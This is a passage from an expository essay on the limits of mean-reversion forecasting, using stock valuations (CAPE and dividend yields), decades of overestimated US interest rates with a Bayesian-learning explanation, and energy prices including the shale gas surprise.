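These figures rely on hindsight. An investor in 1999 could not have compared the dividend yield with its average for 1995 to 2004, because half of those years had not happened yet, and 1999 looks expensive partly because prices later fell. So Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh repeated the exercise using only the data an investor would have had at the time. For each year from 1946, they re-ran the search for shifts and forecast the next year's return.

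The unadjusted ratio forecast returns less accurately than a random walk, which predicts that next year's return will equal the average return so far. The ratio's errors were almost one percentage point a year larger. Adjusting in real time for shifts in the ratio's mean reduced the errors, but not by enough to beat the random walk.

Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh then asked whether the forecasts failed because investors couldn't tell that the average had shifted or because they didn't know the new average. They gave an imaginary investor the averages of both regimes, calculated from the full data, but left her to judge from current data which regime she was in. Her typical error was 15.9 percent. Telling her the date of the shift as well reduced it only to about 15.5 percent. When she had to estimate everything herself, the error was between 16.5 and 16.8 percent, depending on the method. This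 was the only case in which she did worse than the random walk.

Uncertainty about the date of the shift mattered little, because a large shift becomes obvious fairly soon. In 1995 the investor already thought it more likely than not that the ratio had moved to a lower regime. Estimating the new average was harder. An investor who discovers in 2001 that the mean moved in 1995 has only six yearly observations from which to estimate it, and those six include the most extreme share prices on record. This seriously limits the advice to adjust for shifts, because forecasters can be right that the old average no longer applies and still have no reliable estimate of the new one.

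### Why the average might have moved

If the dividend yield stays constant, the return that investors require (r) equals the yield plus the growth rate of dividends (g), so

dividend yield = r − g

Small changes in r or g have large effects on stock prices. Suppose investors require a return of 6 percent a year and dividends grow by 2 percent, so the dividend yield is 4 percent. If investors come to accept 5 percent, the yield falls to 3 percent and the price rises by a third for the same dividend. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh estimate that a fall of 2.6 percentage points in the required return, or a rise of 2.5 points in long-run growth, would be enough to explain the whole shift of 1991.

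Faster growth would justify the higher prices without lowering future returns, but a lower required return means lower returns from now on. While the required return is falling, however, prices rise and returns are high. Thirty years of good returns are therefore compatible with a lower expected return in the future.

The data up to 2004 gave little support to the growth explanation. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh excluded companies listed on NASDAQ, many of them young firms that paid no dividends, and found that dividend growth averaged 5.45 percent a year up to 1991 and 5.46 percent afterwards. Companies buying back their own shares instead of paying dividends explained less than a quarter of the fall in the dividend yield, and the rest also appeared in the ratio of prices to earnings.

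One possible cause of lower required returns is that owning shares became cheaper and safer for ordinary people. Carlson and colleagues report that the average annual fee on share funds fell by 0.76 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, and that by then small investors could buy a fund tracking the whole market for an annual fee of less than 0.2 percent. They also cite an estimate that wider ownership and better diversification could explain about half the gap between the price-earnings ratio of the late 1990s, around 32, and its historical average of 14.5. Campbell and Shiller were unconvinced, because wealthy people have always owned most shares and never faced much of a barrier to buying them.

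Low interest rates are another possible explanation. Siegel notes that government bonds had returned 2.95 percent a year after inflation since 1871, and that in January 2015 an inflation-protected bond offered 0.5 percent. Investors with such poor alternatives might reasonably pay more for shares. Arnott and colleagues replied that American bonds also yielded about 2 percent in the 1950s, when CAPE was between 10 and 20, and that European shares traded at 16 times earnings in 2017 with interest rates near zero. The European comparison is harder to answer than the 1950s one, because most of the proposed causes should have raised valuations everywhere.

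Siegel's own explanation was that accounting rules introduced in 1993 and 2001 made companies write down assets that had lost value, but did not let them record most gains until they sold. When the internet company AOL agreed to buy Time Warner in January 2000, the price was far above book value, but that gain never entered the earnings of the index. When the merged company wrote off $99 billion in 2002, the full amount was subtracted from those earnings. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, the reported earnings of the S&P 500 fell by 92 percent, while profits in the national accounts fell by 53 percent. Reported earnings fell by only 67 percent in the Depression, although GDP fell five times as far as it did in 2007 to 2009.

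Arnott and his colleagues objected that national accounts include private companies and ignore the new shares that dilute existing owners. They added that any correction to today's CAPE must also be applied to the historical average. They cited calculations by Edward Tower in which correcting both changed the forecast by less than two points a year in every case. Siegel expected the distortion to last until about 2018, when the terrible earnings of 2008 and 2009 would drop out of the ten-year average. Those earnings have since dropped out, yet CAPE was higher in 2024 than in 2015. Write-downs probably exaggerated the rise for a while, but they can't be the main reason it lasted.

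### Grantham changes sides

Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, had warned for years that high valuations would fall back. In May 2017 he wrote that they were probably here to stay and that "this time seems very, very different". He attributed the change to higher profits. American companies had gained monopoly power, stronger global brands and more political influence, and since 1997 had also benefited from lower interest rates and more borrowing. In his account, the normal level of CAPE had been in the mid-teens until the mid-1990s and in the mid-twenties since.

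Arnott and colleagues published their reply when CAPE was 32. They accepted that 16.6, the average since 1881, was a poor guess for the current norm, and preferred a line rising from about 12 in 1881 to 19 in 2017. But they thought Grantham had explained why profits had grown, not shown that they would keep growing fast. High profits raise both the price and the earnings in CAPE's denominator, so a permanently higher ratio is justified only if earnings keep growing faster than they used to.

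They doubted that this could happen. Profits had risen from about 6 percent of GDP to more than 9 percent, mostly at the expense of wages, and they expected a political reaction. Ten-year periods of fast earnings growth had tended to be followed by slow growth. Real earnings per share had peaked in 1916, when profits were close to a record share of GDP, and did not pass that peak until 1950.

Their forecast was a real return of 0.4 percent a year over ten years. It assumed that CAPE would go only halfway back to its historical norm, much like the half-and-half average in the earlier worked example. They also calculated that a 5 percent return, with a 2 percent dividend yield and normal earnings growth, would require CAPE to reach 37 by 2027, and they called such assumptions "heroic".

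The threshold rule from the worked example gives a rough idea of how confident in the old average a forecaster needed to be to predict a full return to it. Arnott and his colleagues put one standard deviation of CAPE at about 7.4 points, but part of that spread comes from the gap between the regimes before and after 1990. Removing it leaves about 5.5 points within each regime. The average shifted by 12.5 points, so the threshold is (5.5/12.5)², or about 19 percent. Anyone in 2017 who gave the higher average more than about one chance in five should therefore have preferred a no-change forecast to a full return to 14. Grantham's case was strong enough that few people who had read both sides could have put his chances below 20 percent.

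CAPE has since passed 37. Arnott and his colleagues expected it to fall by 2.8 percent a year over the decade ending in late 2027, but so far it has risen by about 2.6 percent a year. A crash before the decade ends could still make their forecast correct. Grantham was right that CAPE no longer tended to return to its old average, but his new average in the mid-twenties may also be wrong, because a CAPE of 40 is about as far above it as 25 was above the historical norm in 2015.

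### Valuations in autumn 2026

CAPE reached 40.3 in September 2026, its highest level since late 1999, according to *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026). *Are Investors Expecting Too Much from the Stock Market?* (Hansen, 2026) reports that American shares returned roughly 24, 22 and 18 percent in the three years after 2022 and were expected to return about 11 percent in 2026. It gives the long-run average as 10 percent before inflation.

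| Forecaster | Forecast return per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Leger's CAPE model | 1.3% | 16 years |
| Vanguard | 4.8–6.8% | 10 years |
| JPMorgan Asset Management | about 7.5% | 10–15 years |
| BlackRock | about 9% | 5 years |

The forecasts cover different periods, but the gap between the highest and lowest is close to what the choice of average alone can produce. A fall in CAPE from 40 to 17 over ten years would lower returns by about 8 percentage points a year, a fall to 26.6 would lower them by about 4, and no fall would leave them unchanged. Vanguard's range moved up from 4.2–6.2 percent within a few months, after share prices fell relative to profits. Leger also stresses that CAPE is little help in predicting the next one to five years, so even a correct long-run forecast doesn't show when a crash would happen.

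The argument about profits has returned, with artificial intelligence in place of monopoly power. In September the Vanguard strategists Aliaga-Díaz and Hallam (2026) wrote in *Implications of rising bond yields* that rising earnings expectations could continue to support share prices, although the market seemed priced for the more optimistic outcomes. Hallam thought the speed of earnings growth was more extreme than the valuations. They named two dangers: slower earnings growth, and a ten-year government bond yield that settles well above 5 percent, which would raise the return investors require from shares. By November Vanguard's *Market perspectives* (2026) forecast US economic growth of about 3 percent in 2027, but warned that in past technology cycles investment sometimes paused before the technology spread and raised productivity.

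Hallam also described how AI could succeed while shares disappoint. If competition and new capacity make AI very cheap, the whole economy gains, but the companies that spent billions building it may never earn the profits needed to justify their share prices. A forecaster who is confident that AI will raise economic growth therefore still has to judge who will keep the gains before forecasting CAPE.

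## Interest rates: decades of forecasts of a return to normal

US interest rates peaked in the early 1980s and then fell, with interruptions, for almost four decades. For most of that time, professional forecasters expected them to rise towards their past averages. By 2020 many had concluded that low rates were normal, and rates then rose much faster than they expected.

The yield on ten-year Treasury notes is the interest rate the US government pays to borrow for ten years. It fell from about 5 percent in June 2007, before the financial crisis, to about 1.8 percent in early 2015. At that time, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget forecasts for Congress, projected that the yield would be 4.6 percent from 2020 onwards, according to Equitable Growth's *The federal budget, interest rates, and savings gluts*. The yield averaged about 2.1 percent in 2019 and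 0.9 percent in 2020, when the pandemic struck.

CBO had made a similar mistake about short-term rates. Barr (2010), *CBO ignores Treasury rally*, reported that CBO expected them to begin a steady rise in 2012, a year later than it had previously forecast. The Federal Reserve kept them near zero until December 2015.

### Forecast errors since the 1980s

CBO regularly checks its old forecasts against what happened, and CBO (2023) compares them with forecasts from the White House and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The table gives the average error in percentage points for forecasts made between the early 1980s and 2021 (2018 for the five-year forecasts). Each error is the average forecast rate over the period the forecast covers minus the average actual rate, so a positive number means the forecasts were too high on average.

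| Rate and period | CBO | White House | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month Treasury bills, two years | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Three-month Treasury bills, five years | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ten-year Treasury notes, two years | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ten-year Treasury notes, five years | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

CBO's five-year forecasts of output growth, by contrast, were only 0.2 points too high on average. The White House's interest rate forecasts look better in the table because some large errors in the other direction partly offset the rest. Its typical error for the ten-year yield over five years was 1.3 points, slightly worse than the other two, at 1.2 points.

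For CBO's ten-year yield forecasts, bias accounts for about a quarter of the mean squared error over two years and about half over five. Bias also makes up a larger share of the error over longer horizons when forecasters assume a return to an outdated mean.

Forecasters kept overestimating interest rates even after decades of experience. Gamber (2017), in *Did Treasury Debt Markets Anticipate the Persistent Decline in Long-Term Interest Rates?*, a CBO working paper, describes private forecasts over three decades as consistently too high, and sometimes much too high. Gamber (2020), in *The Historical Decline in Real Interest Rates and Its Implications*, found that the Blue Chip forecasts of the ten-year yield were more biased from 1997 to 2014 than from 1984 to 1996, while their inflation forecasts became less biased. The increase in bias therefore came from their forecasts of the real interest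 rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation.

The bias also appears over much shorter horizons. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, studied the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. From 1981 to 2019, the average forecast of the three-month Treasury bill rate was too high by 0.18 percentage points one quarter ahead and by 0.70 points four quarters ahead. Forecasters also tended to repeat their errors and to revise too little. When they cut their forecast for the rate three quarters ahead by one point, the rate typically ended up 0.6 points below the new forecast.

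Forecasters underestimated how long interest rates would keep moving in either direction. While the Federal Reserve was cutting rates in 1985–87, 1991–93 and 2001–03, forecasters kept predicting a rise that did not come. When rates rose, as in 1994 and 1999–2000, they rose faster than forecasters expected. The forecasters' errors were mostly on the high side because rates fell further over the period than they rose.

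### Did bond markets do better?

Investors with money at stake might be expected to forecast better than economists answering a survey. Their forecasts are harder to observe, but bond prices give some evidence of them. An investor who wants to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year bond or a succession of three-month bills. If investors demand only a fixed premium for tying up their money, the ten-year yield should equal that premium plus the average short rate they expect over the decade. Economists call this the expectations hypothesis.

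Under the hypothesis, a ten-year yield far above the short rate means that investors expect short rates to rise, and the ten-year yield itself should edge up as the low rates at the start of the period pass. If the gap between the two is 2 points wider than usual, the ten-year yield should rise by about 0.05 points more than usual over the next quarter. Farmer and colleagues' estimates from 1961 to 2019 data imply a fall of about 0.14 points instead.

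This result has two possible explanations. Bond traders may have made the same mistake as the forecasters, or the premium may have changed over time, in which case a high long-term yield is not a pure forecast of future short rates. Yield data alone cannot separate the two.

Some evidence suggests that markets were less wrong than the government. In *The CBO's Interest Rate Projections Might Be Too High*, Cole pointed out that forward rates (the rates on future loans implied by current bond prices) were lower than CBO's projections. Forward rates usually include a premium above the rates investors expect, so investors probably expected even lower rates. But the yield data suggest that investors too were slow to accept that rates would stay low.

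### Why an ideal learner would make the same mistake

Economists have often taken runs of one-sided errors as a sign that forecasters are irrational, since a rational forecaster should notice the pattern and correct it. Farmer and colleagues argue that this test is too strict because it assumes the forecaster already knows the process that generates interest rates. They asked how well a forecaster would do if they had to learn that process from the data, applying the rules of probability perfectly.

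They split the short-term interest rate into two parts:

rate = long-run level + temporary gap

The long-run level follows a random walk, so shocks to it last, while the gap follows the standard model with a mean of zero and persistence f. The forecast h quarters ahead is then

long-run level + f^h × temporary gap

This is the standard model of mean reversion with a mean that can move. How much it moves depends on g, the share of the variance in each quarter's surprise that comes from the long-run level. With g = 0 the mean never moves, and with g = 1 the rate is a random walk. The forecaster sees only the rate and has to infer the long-run level, the gap, f and g.

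Farmer and colleagues' hypothetical forecaster starts in 1951 with beliefs centred on f = 0.76 a quarter and g = 0.09. Suppose the rate then unexpectedly drops by one point. If she knew the level and the gap beforehand, she would treat 0.09 points of the drop as permanent and 0.91 as temporary. A third of the temporary part should remain after four quarters (0.76⁴ = 0.33), so she expects the rate to recover by about 0.6 points within a year. If the true g were 0.5, the best forecast would be a recovery of about 0.33 points. A forecaster whose g is too low will therefore keep expecting rebounds that are too large.

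If the rate stays low for a few years, she lowers her estimate of the long-run level somewhat and forecasts a return to the new level. The professional forecasters did much the same, expecting rates to return to a level close to their average over the previous business cycle. She can revise her estimate fairly quickly, but she takes far longer to learn g, which determines how fast she should revise it.

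The table shows why. It gives how far the long-run level would typically drift in 40 years if the typical quarterly surprise is 0.6 points.

| Permanent share g | Typical surprise in one quarter | Typical drift of the long-run level in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.09 | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.20 | 0.6 points | 3.4 points |

Quarterly surprises are the same size in each row, so they provide little evidence about which row is true. The differences between rows build up only over decades, and forty years of data contain 160 quarterly surprises but only one 40-year drift.

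Farmer and colleagues gave their forecaster the actual interest rate data from 1951 onwards and had her update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which determines how much each observation should change a probability. By the end of the period she had raised f to about 0.9 and g to between 0.1 and 0.2. Her errors from 1981 to 2019 resemble those of professional forecasters.

| Quarters ahead | Average overestimate, professionals | Average overestimate, ideal learner |
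|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Her successive errors also tended to be in the same direction, and she revised her forecasts too little. When Farmer and colleagues computed bond yields from her forecasts, the yields failed the test of the expectations hypothesis much as actual yields do, even though the term premium was held constant.

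They then generated artificial interest rates from the model, so that they could compare her beliefs with the true values as she learned. A decade of data was a "blink in the eye", and after 70 years she was still far from the truth. She made the errors seen in the real data when her initial beliefs put persistence too low, the opposite errors when they put it too high, and neither when they were correct. She learns much faster when a series quickly returns to its mean or repeats a regular cycle, as the weather does.

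The main weakness of the argument is that Farmer and colleagues chose the starting beliefs that best reproduced the errors. They reply that these beliefs cover a wide range of possibilities and fit what anyone could have known in 1951. The yield on consols, British government bonds with no repayment date, never rose above 6 percent between 1727 and 1951, even during the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the United States and Britain had been on gold or silver standards for most of their history, and rates under those standards had been fairly stable over the long run. Nothing in that record suggested that short-term rates would climb for two decades to around 15 percent and then fall to zero.

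A forecaster who started with much vaguer beliefs would have made forecasts closer to no change, but her typical error would have been almost the same. With either set of starting beliefs, the typical error was about 3 percent smaller than the professionals'. The long run of one-sided errors therefore does not prove that the professionals were irrational. But they overestimated rates by more than the ideal learner at every horizon, so irrationality may still explain part of their error.

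A variant of the model may explain why forecasters grew more attached to a fixed mean as rates fell. Farmer and colleagues let the forecaster reset her beliefs about g in 1990, when she might have become convinced that the Federal Reserve would keep inflation low for good. In the best-fitting version, her average estimate of g drops from 0.19 to 0.11. This agrees with Gamber's finding that inflation forecasts improved while forecasts of the real rate got worse. Trust in the Federal Reserve was a good reason to expect stable inflation, but not to expect the real rate to return to its old level.

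### The neutral rate

About three-quarters of CBO's average five-year error on Treasury bills remains after subtracting inflation from both the forecast and the outcome. To explain the errors, economists therefore had to explain why real rates fell.

Forecasters who look five or ten years ahead usually assume that interest rates will return to the neutral rate, the real short-term rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. Central banks can push rates away from it for a while, but inflation falls if they keep rates above it and rises if they keep them below. Obstfeld (2023), in *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates*, prefers to call this long-run rate the natural rate and keeps "neutral" for the rate that would stabilise inflation today, but most economists use the two words interchangeably.

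Neither rate can be observed. The economist John H. Williams wrote of the natural rate in 1931 that "like faith, it is seen by its works." He reasoned that if prices are stable, the central bank's rate must have matched the natural rate. Economists can estimate past values of the natural rate more easily than they can forecast future ones.

Raw yields exaggerate the fall in the neutral rate. Real ten-year yields in the United States averaged 6.7 percent from 1981 to 1985 and 0.8 percent from 2013 to 2018, a fall of 5.9 points. But in the early 1980s the Federal Reserve was holding rates above neutral to bring down inflation, and in the later period it was holding them below neutral to revive the economy. Gamber reports that studies trying to remove these temporary effects find the neutral rate fell by 1 to 3 points. So part of the fall in yields was an ordinary return from an extreme. A forecaster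 in 1983 who expected real rates to revert would have been right at first, but rates then kept falling past the old average.

Most explanations involve the balance between saving and investment. The interest rate that matches the two falls when people want to save more or firms want to borrow less. The table summarises the studies Gamber reviewed, which cover somewhat different periods and countries.

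| Proposed cause | Why it would lower real rates | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slower economic growth | Firms have fewer profitable uses for borrowed money | Almost nothing to about 2.5 points |
| Ageing populations | More people are in their peak saving years, and a slow-growing workforce needs less new equipment | About 1 to 2 points |
| High saving in emerging economies, especially China | Lenders have more money to offer | About 0.25 points |
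| Demand for safe assets | Investors accept lower interest on government debt | About half of the fall since 1980 |
| Rising inequality | Rich households save more of their income | About a fifth of the fall since 1980 |

The effects cannot simply be added up, because the causes overlap. For example, an ageing population also slows growth and raises demand for safe assets. Rising government debt and social spending put upward pressure on rates over the same period. According to one study, the neutral rate would have fallen below zero without that pressure.

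The growth explanation is the most disputed. In textbook theory, faster growth raises real rates. Growth and real rates have moved together since the Second World War, but in data going back to the early 1800s the relationship is weak and sometimes negative.

Knowing the causes would have helped forecasters only a little, because economists also disagreed about their future effects. Ageing lowers rates while workers are saving for retirement and may raise them once those workers retire and spend their savings. One study predicted that ageing would raise rates by one percentage point by 2030, and another that it would lower them by half a point by 2050.

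### Which past counts as normal

CBO explained in its 2017 review of its record that it had changed how it forecast interest rates, partly because of its past errors. It now takes the average from a benchmark period and adjusts it for changes in the causes above, instead of assuming a return to a historical average. The benchmark is 1995 to 2004, when, by CBO's estimate, monetary policy was neutral on average, inflation was stable and recessions were mild.

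The real ten-year yield averaged 2.96 percent in those years. In September 2020 CBO estimated that slower growth, higher saving and the other changes would lower it by 1.81 points, to 1.15 percent, by 2031–35. With inflation of 2.23 percent, the forecast nominal yield was 3.38 percent. For 2046–50 CBO expected rising federal debt to offset most of the downward pressure, and it forecast a nominal yield of 4.56 percent.

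This is a more careful forecast than a return to a fixed mean, but it still depends on the benchmark. Rates were already falling in the second half of the benchmark period, 1995–2004. Gamber explains that CBO treats that fall as temporary. Had CBO treated it as lasting, its projections would have been lower. Gamber lists separating temporary from lasting movements among the method's main difficulties.

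The choice matters because different periods give very different averages. Real long-term rates have averaged as follows.

| Period | Countries | Average real long-term rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1876–1983, excluding the world wars and 1946–83 | 17 advanced economies | 3.5% |
| 1981–85 | United States | 6.7% |
| 1995–2004 | United States | 3.0% |
| 1984–2018 | 17 advanced economies | 3.0% |
| 2013–18 | United States | 0.8% |

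The average in the first row depends heavily on a judgment about which years to include. Real rates were low from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, so the recent fall could be a return to normal after the exceptional 1980s. Some economists reject this reading because postwar governments kept rates artificially low. They capped the interest that banks could pay on savings, restricted flows of money abroad, and sometimes required pension funds to lend to the state. The low rates of the 2010s look much more unusual if a forecaster leaves out the postwar decades.

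Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing assembled eight centuries of data on long-term real rates. As Obstfeld reports, they found that rates have fallen by an average of 1.6 basis points (0.016 percentage points) a year since the early fourteenth century. On their account, both the high rates of the 1980s and the low rates after 2008 were brief departures from this trend. Earlier research by Gregory Clark also found a long decline, from above 10 percent before 1400 to about 2 percent on comparable investments now, an average of at least 1.3 basis points a year.

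If they are right, real rates revert to a falling trend instead of a fixed level, much as Perron proposed that output reverts to a rising one. The average of any long sample then overstates today's norm, by about 0.8 percentage points for the past 100 years and about 5.6 for the past 700. Extending the sample further back, which usually makes an average more reliable, would make this one less accurate.

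The trend is of limited use for forecasting the next decade, though. It implies a fall of only 0.16 percentage points in ten years. Over the 40 years after 1980, it implies a fall of 0.64 points, but real long-term rates in advanced economies fell by about 3.7 points. Departures from the trend are far larger than the trend over any period that matters to a budget office. Some of the long-run decline may also reflect safer borrowers, since loans to medieval rulers and cities carried risks that a modern Treasury note does not.

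### The reversal after 2021

By 2020 many forecasters no longer expected interest rates to return to their old normal. That August the Federal Reserve published figures, with a speech by its chair, Jerome Powell, showing that its officials had lowered their estimate of the long-run level of their policy rate from 4.25 percent in 2012 to 2.5 percent. Lawrence Summers had gone further, arguing that the rich economies might be stuck in "secular stagnation", in which people want to save so much more than firms want to invest that the neutral rate stays below zero. In 2019 he and Łukasz Rachel expected the neutral rate to stay near its low level for the next decade and well beyond.

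Inflation then surged in 2021 and 2022, further than forecasters had expected, and central banks raised rates sharply. In 2022, the ten-year yield passed 3.38 percent, the level CBO had forecast for 2031–35. CBO's projection of the 2026 yield rose from 2.5 percent in January 2021 to 4.1 percent in February 2026 (House Budget Committee 2026).

The table compares four CBO forecasts of the ten-year yield, each with the no-change forecast made on the same date. The June 2024 projection comes from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *New CBO Projections Show Lower Short-Term Rates than Previously Expected*.

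| Forecast made | Year forecast | CBO | No change | Outcome or latest projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 2020 | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Early 2015 | 2025 | 4.6% | 1.8% | 4.1% (end of year) |
| January 2021 | 2026 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% (projected) |
| June 2024 | 2027 | 3.6% | 4.5% | 4.3% (projected) |

The forecast made in 2015 was 3.7 points too high for 2020 but only half a point too high for the end of 2025. The smaller error was partly luck, since the forecast did not anticipate a pandemic and a burst of inflation. But anyone who judged it in 2020 would have dismissed its assumption that rates would return to their old level, and would have been wrong about the next five years.

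Correcting for past bias would also have made the forecast worse. CBO's five-year forecasts of the ten-year yield had been 0.9 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting that amount from the January 2021 projection would have given a forecast of 1.6 percent for 2026 and increased the error from 1.6 points to 2.5. This kind of correction helps only while the mean keeps moving in the same direction.

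In June 2024 CBO was again forecasting a return to normal, but this time it expected the yield to fall, from 4.5 percent to 3.6 percent by 2027. The years of low rates had led it to lower its estimate of normal. It has since raised the 3.6 percent forecast by 0.7 points. Farmer and colleagues' data end in 2019, but their forecaster would behave the same way. She lowers her estimate of the long-run level only after years of low rates, and then keeps the lower estimate when rates next rise.

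Economists disagree about whether the rise will last. Summers guessed in 2023 that secular stagnation would not return, while Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wrote that year that it was not over. In a 2025 revision of his paper, Obstfeld noted that expected long-term real rates were back to about where they had been just before the financial crisis. He thought that ageing, slow productivity growth and demand for safe assets might still pull them down. Larger government deficits, geopolitical tension, weaker global trade and productivity gains from AI could keep them up. Some economists have therefore looked for signs of AI in real rates.

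Forecasters now predict little change in interest rates. In January 2026, CBO (2026) projected that the ten-year yield would rise from 4.1 percent at the end of 2025 to 4.3 percent at the end of 2027, and would be at the same level at the end of 2028. According to American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*, CBO expected the rise because the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds would recover from its recent lows. The private forecasters in Wolters Kluwer's *Blue Chip Financial Forecasts* (2025) expected short-term rates to decline gently, with the Federal Reserve's policy rate settling at about 3.1 percent. The publisher advised readers to treat such long-range projections with caution.

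A yield of 4.3 percent minus CBO's inflation forecast of 2.3 percent gives a real yield of about 2 percent in 2028. That is roughly halfway between the 2013–18 average and the average for CBO's benchmark period, so the forecast in effect gives the two periods similar weight.

In February, CBO (2026) gave 3.5 to 4.8 percent as the likely range for the ten-year yield. In September, Vanguard's strategists warned of a yield well above 5 percent, which would be above CBO's range. Most of CBO's errors since the 1980s have been forecasts that were too high.

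## Energy prices: shale gas, oil shocks and the falling cost of solar power

Fuel prices should be easier to forecast than share valuations or interest rates, because producers respond to price changes in ways that pull prices back towards the cost of production. As Schwartz and Smith (2000) explain in *Short-Term Variations and Long-Term Dynamics in Commodity Prices*, producers take time to respond, so prices can stay high or low for a while before they return.

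The level they return to can also move, because deposits run out, drilling improves and governments change the rules. Schwartz and Smith therefore split the oil price into a long-run level that drifts and a temporary gap that fades, much as Farmer and colleagues later did for interest rates. Nobody can observe the two parts directly, but futures prices help separate them. The price of oil for delivery in several years depends mostly on the long-run level, while the price for delivery next month also includes the gap. On 16 May 1996, when oil cost $19.61 a barrel, Schwartz and Smith estimated the long-run level at $17.41 and the half-life of the gap at about seven months. Most of the uncertainty in their forecast came from the gap over the first few months and from the long-run level beyond a few years.

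### Reversion to a moving target

Pindyck (1999), in *The long-run evolution of energy prices*, asked whether models of this kind could help forecasters over 20 years or more, and used up to 127 years of prices for oil, coal and natural gas. The theory behind the study goes back to Harold Hotelling, the statistician whose review exposed Secrist's mistake. In its simplest form, the price of a fuel in year t is

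price = c + s × e^(rt)

Here c is the cost of extraction, r is the interest rate and s is a scarcity premium. The premium grows at the interest rate because the owner of a limited deposit could otherwise do better by selling the fuel now and investing the money. Higher demand raises the premium and larger reserves lower it. Demand, reserves and extraction costs change unpredictably, so Pindyck argued that prices should revert to a trend line whose height and slope keep changing.

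*An Identification-Robust Test for Time-Varying Parameters in the Dynamics of Energy Prices* (Bernard, Dufour and colleagues, 2011) extended Pindyck's data to 2006 and tested the idea. The table gives the paper's estimates of yearly persistence, with half-lives calculated as in the standard model.

| Fuel | Persistence, fixed trend | Half-life | Persistence, moving trend | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
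| Oil | 0.81 | 3 years | 0.71 | 2 years |
| Coal | 0.92 | 8 years | 0.81 | 3 years |
| Gas | 0.93 | 10 years | 0.81 | 3 years |

As with dividend yields, energy prices seem to return to their trend much faster when the trend is allowed to move, but the evidence that it moves is uneven. Bernard and colleagues found strong evidence of a moving trend for coal and gas but none for oil. The evidence for gas disappeared when they allowed for greater price volatility after the United States began to deregulate its gas market in 1978.

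They also tested how well the models forecast prices. For oil and coal, they used only data from before 1976 to forecast every year from 1976 to 2006. For gas, they started in 1996. The table gives the mean squared errors of the logarithm of the price.

| Forecast | Oil | Coal | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a fixed level | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Return to a fixed straight trend | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
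| Return to a moving trend | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Return to a curved trend | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.81 |
| No change | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

An error of 0.64 means the oil price forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2. The fixed level did worst for oil, where the no-change forecast beat every kind of reversion in the table. Pindyck's moving trend did best for coal. For gas, a straight line did best, and a curve fitted to the past did by far the worst. No single anchor worked for all three fuels, although they are close substitutes in many uses.

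The process driving energy prices has probably changed again since Pindyck wrote. Joutz and Yucel's *Revisiting "The Long-Run Evolution of Energy Prices"* extended the data to 2012 and reported signs of structural shifts since 1996. They suggested new ways of producing gas as one cause.

### Shale gas

Each year the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, publishes projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The main projection, the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay in place and most trends continue. The EIA stresses that it is not a statement of what will happen, but it is a clear record of what a well-informed forecaster would have projected from past trends.

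In the 1990s American power stations paid about $2.40 per million British thermal units of gas (roughly a thousand cubic feet). The price reached $8.24 in 2005 and $9.02 in 2008. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), the 2008 edition of the outlook projected that the price would fall from $7.40 in 2009 to $5.81 in 2021, in 2006 dollars. It also projected that output would stay between 19 and 20 trillion cubic feet a year, with imports meeting the rest of demand. So the EIA expected the price to fall only part of the way back to its 1990s level.

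Geologists had long known that shale, a dense rock, held large amounts of gas, but the gas flows through it too slowly for an ordinary vertical well to be profitable. Drillers solved this problem by turning the well sideways so that it ran a long distance through the shale, and by pumping in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock and hold the cracks open. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), productivity began to rise at an unprecedented rate around 2008. Longer horizontal sections, better fracturing and higher recovery rates lowered the cost of production.

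The table, calculated from the EIA's figures, compares prices and output before and after.

| Period | Average price, 2020 dollars | Average yearly output, trillion cubic feet |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–99 | $3.80 | 18.7 |
| 2000–08 | $8.00 | 19.1 |
| 2009–14 | $5.30 | 23.1 |
| 2015–20 | $3.20 | 29.8 |

Between the first two periods the gas price more than doubled, but output rose by only 2 percent. Higher prices usually bring more supply, so it was reasonable to think that cheap gas was running out. After 2008 the price fell, and output rose by more than half. Weak demand could have lowered the price, but it would also have lowered output, so only a fall in the cost of supply explains both changes.

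Gas became expensive for nine years and then returned to its old price, which looks like ordinary mean reversion if one considers only the price. The EIA's 2000 edition, written before the rise, was only 2 percent too low for 2013, while the 2008 edition was 61 percent too high. But the 2000 edition was right by luck, because it predicted neither the price spike nor the new source of supply that ended it. High prices probably encouraged companies to experiment with shale, so supply did eventually respond, but through a new technology that changed the cost to which the price returned.

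The EIA adjusted gradually. The table shows how far successive editions missed the outcome for 2019.

| Edition | Price of gas in 2019 | Output in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 161% too high | 42% too low |
| 2010 | 160% too high | 41% too low |
| 2012 | 87% too high | 26% too low |
| 2014 | 102% too high | 16% too low |
| 2016 | 70% too high | 12% too low |
| 2018 | 42% too high | 7% too low |

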